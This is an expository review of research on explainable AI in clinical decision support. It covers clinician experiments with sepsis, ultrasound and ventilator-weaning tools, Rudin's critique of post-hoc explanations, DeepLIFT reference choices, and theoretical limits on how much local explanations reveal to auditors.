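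The case against long rankings is persuasive, but it is based on how experts in general make decisions, not on how clinicians respond to explanations of a model. The York group knew this, and in 2023 it announced experiments to measure clinicians' performance and their understanding of the system.

York does not appear to have published results from these experiments. A follow-up study, *Contextual design requirements for decision-support tools involved in weaning patients* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2024), examines how consultants in English intensive-care units take patients off ventilators and where software might help them. This is useful groundwork, since tools that do not fit a hospital's routine tend to fall out of use, but the study does not test any explanations.

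### Experiments on trust and influence

Other researchers have run experiments of the kind York planned. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each treat 16 simulated sepsis patients on a computer. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with feature importance scores.

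Compared with no advice, AI advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. For the vasopressor, the average shift was the same with and without an explanation. There was no link between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the explained advice. Some doctors complained that the inputs listed as important made no physiological sense.

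This experiment measured influence, not the quality of decisions, because nobody knows the correct doses for such patients. It also tested only simple feature importance, which York considers insufficient by itself. The result therefore fits York's criticism of rankings but does not show that York's alternative would work better.

Research on trust is similarly inconclusive. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians generally welcome explanations but complain that they take too much mental effort or do not match clinical knowledge. In one study it describes, clinicians trusted a tool for predicting a blood-clotting disorder just as much without explanations as with them, and found the most detailed explanations too complex. In another, 24 intensive-care clinicians considered sepsis advice more useful when it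 came with explanations. Some still ignored the advice, while others relied on it, negotiated with it or treated it as one more piece of evidence.

*Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* reports that the format of an explanation also affects clinicians' trust, and that clinicians preferred a heatmap of SHAP scores that showed trends over time. But clinicians can like an explanation that does not deserve their trust. In a sepsis study covered by Gambetti and colleagues, 78% of physicians were satisfied with LIME's explanations, although the researchers found those explanations inconsistent.

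### Do explanations improve decisions?

A better test needs a task with a known answer. For *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They first worked alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with both predictions and explanations. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of images from the training data.

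| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The predictions clearly helped. The further improvement with explanations was small enough to be due to chance, and practice might account for some of it, since everyone saw the explanations last. Confidence rose slightly but reliably, while the fall in trust could be due to chance. Explanations made no clear difference to how often participants relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate.

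The averages hide large differences between people. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% of the time with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Unlike in the sepsis experiment, those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand predicted who would benefit.

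The model alone was wrong by an average of 9.4 days, and people given its predictions and explanations did considerably worse, so this team failed by York's standard. However, the participants do not normally estimate fetal age by eye, and ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

Gambetti and colleagues describe a more encouraging case, a tool that predicts complications after surgery and shows the three factors that contributed most to each prediction. Physicians who used it became better at sorting patients by risk, with a net improvement of 12% for kidney injury and 16% for admission to intensive care. Three factors is close to the number of cues experts use, but the tool showed its prediction and its reasons together, so most of the improvement may have come from the prediction.

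Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from real AI systems. They write that the value of explainable AI in practice still needs to be proven and that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate it.

### When the model is wrong

Safety depends especially on what clinicians do with bad AI advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each doctor treated six sepsis cases. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations and made two of the six dangerous.

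The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, so doctors might miss subtler errors more often.

Every recommendation came with four explanations, so this experiment cannot show how many errors the doctors would have caught without them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations did not clearly attract more attention, though the sample was too small to rule this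 out. The doctors probably recognised most of the dangerous doses from their own medical knowledge.

Clinicians with less knowledge of the problem may have no such protection. In their dosing paper, Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin condition. Explanations do not reliably solve this problem and can make it worse. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which clinicians made worse decisions when the model's wrong advice came with an explanation.

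## How far post-hoc explanations can be trusted as evidence

The experiments with clinicians tested how people react to explanations, not whether the explanations were true. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it.

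A simple model that is used to explain a black box and agrees with it on 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%. Running both models on every case would expose the disagreements, but it would not show whether the models agree for the same reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the predictions of one that does not.

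An explanation can be true but incomplete, so the claim that explanations "must be wrong" goes a little too far. For example, one of York's counterfactuals is an altered patient record that the ventilator network scores at 0.17. That is an exact fact about the network, though it reveals little about other records. The objection is stronger against approximations such as LIME, because a simplified copy of a model has to differ from it somewhere. It is also stronger against feature scores, which compress a complicated calculation into one number per input.

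Rudin would use interpretable models instead, and denies that they are normally less accurate when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. Three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of this proposal would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

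### York's reply and the spider diagram

The York researchers accept much of this. Jia and colleagues repeat Rudin's remark about post-hoc explanations and prefer an interpretable model when performance is similar. When performance differs, they want developers to weigh it against explainability and record their reasons in the safety case. McDermid and colleagues add that interpretable models are often less powerful and might not do the job well enough.

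*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a more forceful version of the same case, that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's rule also needs a clear line between interpretable models and the rest, and *No silver bullet* points out that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. For some systems, an interpretable model is no longer an option. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, observes that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. But York could have chosen an interpretable model for the ventilator system, because its network takes in only 25 facts about a patient.

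York's reply relies on what Jia and colleagues call a spider diagram of safety, a hexagon with an axis for each of six properties: performance, robustness, explainability, data management, the human-machine interface, and other safety controls. One such control is a rule that triggers an emergency response when someone types certain words into an online triage service. The area inside the hexagon gives a rough impression of how safe the system is. On this view, a neural network is not unsafe merely because it is opaque, since explainability is only one of the six properties.

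Nobody can yet draw this diagram accurately for a real system. Test scores can represent performance, and the distance to a counterfactual can represent robustness. For data management and explainability, Jia and colleagues have criteria but no agreed way to turn them into scores. They find the other safety controls hard to measure.

Better measurements would not solve the whole problem, because the area is a poor summary. If each score runs from 0 to 1, the system's share of the full hexagon is

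(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₆ + r₆r₁) / 6

where r₁ to r₆ are the scores in order around the hexagon. A system with no robustness at all and full marks elsewhere still keeps two-thirds of the area. The order of the axes matters too. A system with two scores of 0 and four of 1 covers half the hexagon if the zeros are neighbours, but only a third if they are opposite each other. Setting a minimum score for each property would avoid both problems.

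### Did the ventilator model need to be opaque?

York did roughly what Rudin's weaker proposal would require. Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model on the same data.

| Model | AUC-ROC | Interpretable? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 | No |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 | Yes |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 | No |
| Decision tree | 0.808 | Yes |
| Plain neural network | 0.784 | No |
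| Random forest | 0.748 | No |

Given one case from each class, the convolutional network ranks them in the wrong order 7.7% of the time, compared with 17.3% for logistic regression. On these figures, York's rule allows the convolutional network.

Two of the other results are odd. The plain neural network does worse than both interpretable models, yet the deep network in the 2021 paper by McDermid and colleagues did about as well as the convolutional one (both scored 0.93 to 0.94). Jia and colleagues do not explain the difference. The random forest also does worse than a single decision tree, though it combines many trees and usually does better. Until someone explains these results, it is hard to know whether the interpretable models could also have done better.

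Rudin questions whether it is fair to judge interpretable models by comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a modern deep network. York's comparison likewise includes only two familiar interpretable designs. It omits generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, even though Jia and colleagues list them as interpretable.

Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed data set, because an interpretable model helps developers find and correct faults in the data. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, while correcting the data improved the results significantly. A safety case that relies on a performance gap should therefore state which interpretable models the developers tried and how much work they put into each.

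### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it fits what experts already believe, and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. York's evidence for clinical association is that DeepLIFT's ranking of inputs matches clinical knowledge, which tests only plausibility. The network may rely on the inputs ranked highest, or it may rely on something else while DeepLIFT happens to produce a sensible ranking. Clinicians who see only the ranking cannot tell which is true.

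York's safety argument includes a claim that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice, based on the method's general strengths with neural networks, but no claim that its scores are accurate for this particular network. One way to check the scores would be to shuffle the values of a highly ranked input among patients. If shuffling alertness barely changed the network's advice, alertness should not be ranked first.

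Researchers can also test explanations on models with known faults. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading clues in training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for, and concluded that they may not. Rudin is more hopeful. She describes a network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which describes the equipment rather than the disease, and thinks that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the fault.

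With DeepLIFT, the ranking also depends on the reference input. McDermid and colleagues say that the reference should represent an uninformative background, such as a black image. York used the lowest value of every input. This hardly fits that description, because a patient with the lowest heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and alertness would be close to death.

An invented model shows how much this can matter. It adds 0.1 to its output for each point on the Richmond alertness scale and 0.005 for each heartbeat per minute. For a patient with an alertness of −1 and a heart rate of 100, DeepLIFT would give these scores:

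| Reference | Alertness | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest values (−5 and 40) | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.005 × 60 = 0.3 |
| Typical values (−1 and 80) | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 |

Alertness ranks first when the patient is compared with one reference and last when compared with the other, although the model and the patient are the same. Both calculations are correct, so developers who use such a ranking as evidence should show that it holds for several reasonable references.

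It is hard to choose the most reliable explanation method because researchers disagree on how to measure reliability. Jia and colleagues cite two conflicting evaluations of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. In the first, plain gradients and a method called GradCAM both passed two basic checks. One check replaces the network's learned weights with random values, and the other puts random labels on its training images. A method fails if its maps hardly change. In the second evaluation, GradCAM was among the most interpretable and reliable methods, but plain gradients did not stand out. The two results may both be right, since a method can pass a minimum test and still be mediocre. Even so, a developer could cite the first evaluation to defend plain gradients, and a critic could cite the second to challenge them.

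Post-hoc explanations are particularly hard to trust when developers have something to gain. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider cases where the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. Different methods often explain the same prediction differently, so a company could pick whichever explanation looks best. An outside auditor could collect many predictions and explanations and check them for consistency. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out limits on how many queries this takes and conclude that such auditing is difficult.

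### What an explanation tells an auditor

Even an explanation that an honest developer has computed perfectly may provide little information. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether a local explanation adds anything to the prediction it explains. Faithfulness does not guarantee that it does, because an explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but useless.

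Their definition starts from what the auditor already knows, which is that the model belongs to some family, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Seeing the prediction for one patient rules out every model in the family that would have predicted something else. Seeing the explanation rules out models that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the models that remain form a less complex family than before:

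Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

F_predict contains the models that match the prediction, and F_explain contains those that match both the prediction and the explanation. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. Calculating it involves picking n patients at random, labelling each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finding the model in the family whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over many repetitions. If a family can fit any labels, knowing that a model belongs to it gives no information about how the model treats other patients.

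Suppose the auditor knows that a model with one input, x, is a straight line. At x = 2 the output is 0.6, and the explanation gives the slope there as 0.1. Only the line 0.4 + 0.1x fits, so the auditor now knows the output everywhere. But suppose the line may have tiny ripples:

f(x) = 0.4 + 0.1x + 0.001 sin(1000x)

The ripples never move the output more than 0.001 from the line, but the slope now varies between −0.9 and 1.1. The slope at one point describes the ripple there and gives almost no information about the line.

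Günther and colleagues prove that popular methods have this problem whenever the family is flexible enough. Gradients and ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable (its output has no jumps or sharp corners). SHAP scores are uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. The proofs start with a model that fits the coin-toss labels and change it in regions so small that it still fits them but also has the required explanation, so the explanation has not reduced the family's ability to fit noise.

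Explanations become informative when the auditor has additional guarantees:

- **The model is simple.** Gradients are informative if the model's slope is limited and cannot change too quickly, and SHAP scores are informative for trees of limited depth.
- **The explanation is stable.** A gradient is informative if the model's slope is limited and the developer guarantees that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the patient.
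- **The counterfactual is the nearest one.** This guarantees that no closer record would receive a different prediction.

These results apply most directly to local feature importance, such as the KernelSHAP scores that McDermid and colleagues suggest for accident investigators. The proof for SHAP covers deep trees, not neural networks, but Günther and colleagues regard it as one instance of a more general problem. They do not analyse DeepLIFT, but they think integrated gradients, which average the slope of the model's output along a path from a reference input to the patient's data, might behave differently because the path crosses a larger region. McDermid and colleagues say DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well, so it remains open whether the problem affects York's ranking.

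York's counterfactuals fare worse, because the program that generated them may have missed nearer ones.

Influential instances may escape the problem, since they connect a prediction to the training data and are not among the methods that Günther and colleagues analyse. Adebayo and colleagues included rankings of training examples in their tests, but they studied faults that nobody suspected, whereas the York researchers already suspected a problem involving patients with failed extubations.

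The definition is limited because it classes an explanation as informative or not, without measuring how much it reveals. An auditor of a real ventilator network would also know more about the network than that it is differentiable. A developer who offers local explanations as evidence should include this extra knowledge in the safety case, for instance as a proven limit on how fast the network's output can change. Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations without such additions are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses of AI.

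### Evidence that does not rely on explanations

York also asks for other kinds of evidence, such as performance tests, which show how often a model is wrong, regardless of how it reaches its outputs. The AUC-ROC summarises performance over every threshold, but the ventilator network gives its advice only at 0.5. A safety case also needs to include the number of patients the network would identify as ready too early at that threshold, and the number it would identify too late.

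Coverage measures show how much of a system the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, engineers check that their tests have run every branch of the code. The obvious equivalent for a neural network is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests have activated, but Jia and colleagues note that researchers dispute its value. A neuron that causes no errors in one test may still contribute to errors in combination with other neurons. Low coverage is still a useful warning, because it means that there is no test evidence for part of the network.

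Formal verification could guarantee that a system's advice stays the same when a patient's record changes within a set limit, which York's counterfactuals cannot. Some verification tools can handle networks with millions of neurons. However, someone still has to set that limit, and proving that the advice is stable does not prove that it is right.

Clinical trials measure what happens to patients when clinicians use the system, which none of the other evidence does. But they can easily miss rare harms. If bad advice seriously injures one patient in 5,000, there is about an 82% chance that a trial with 1,000 patients will include no such injury.
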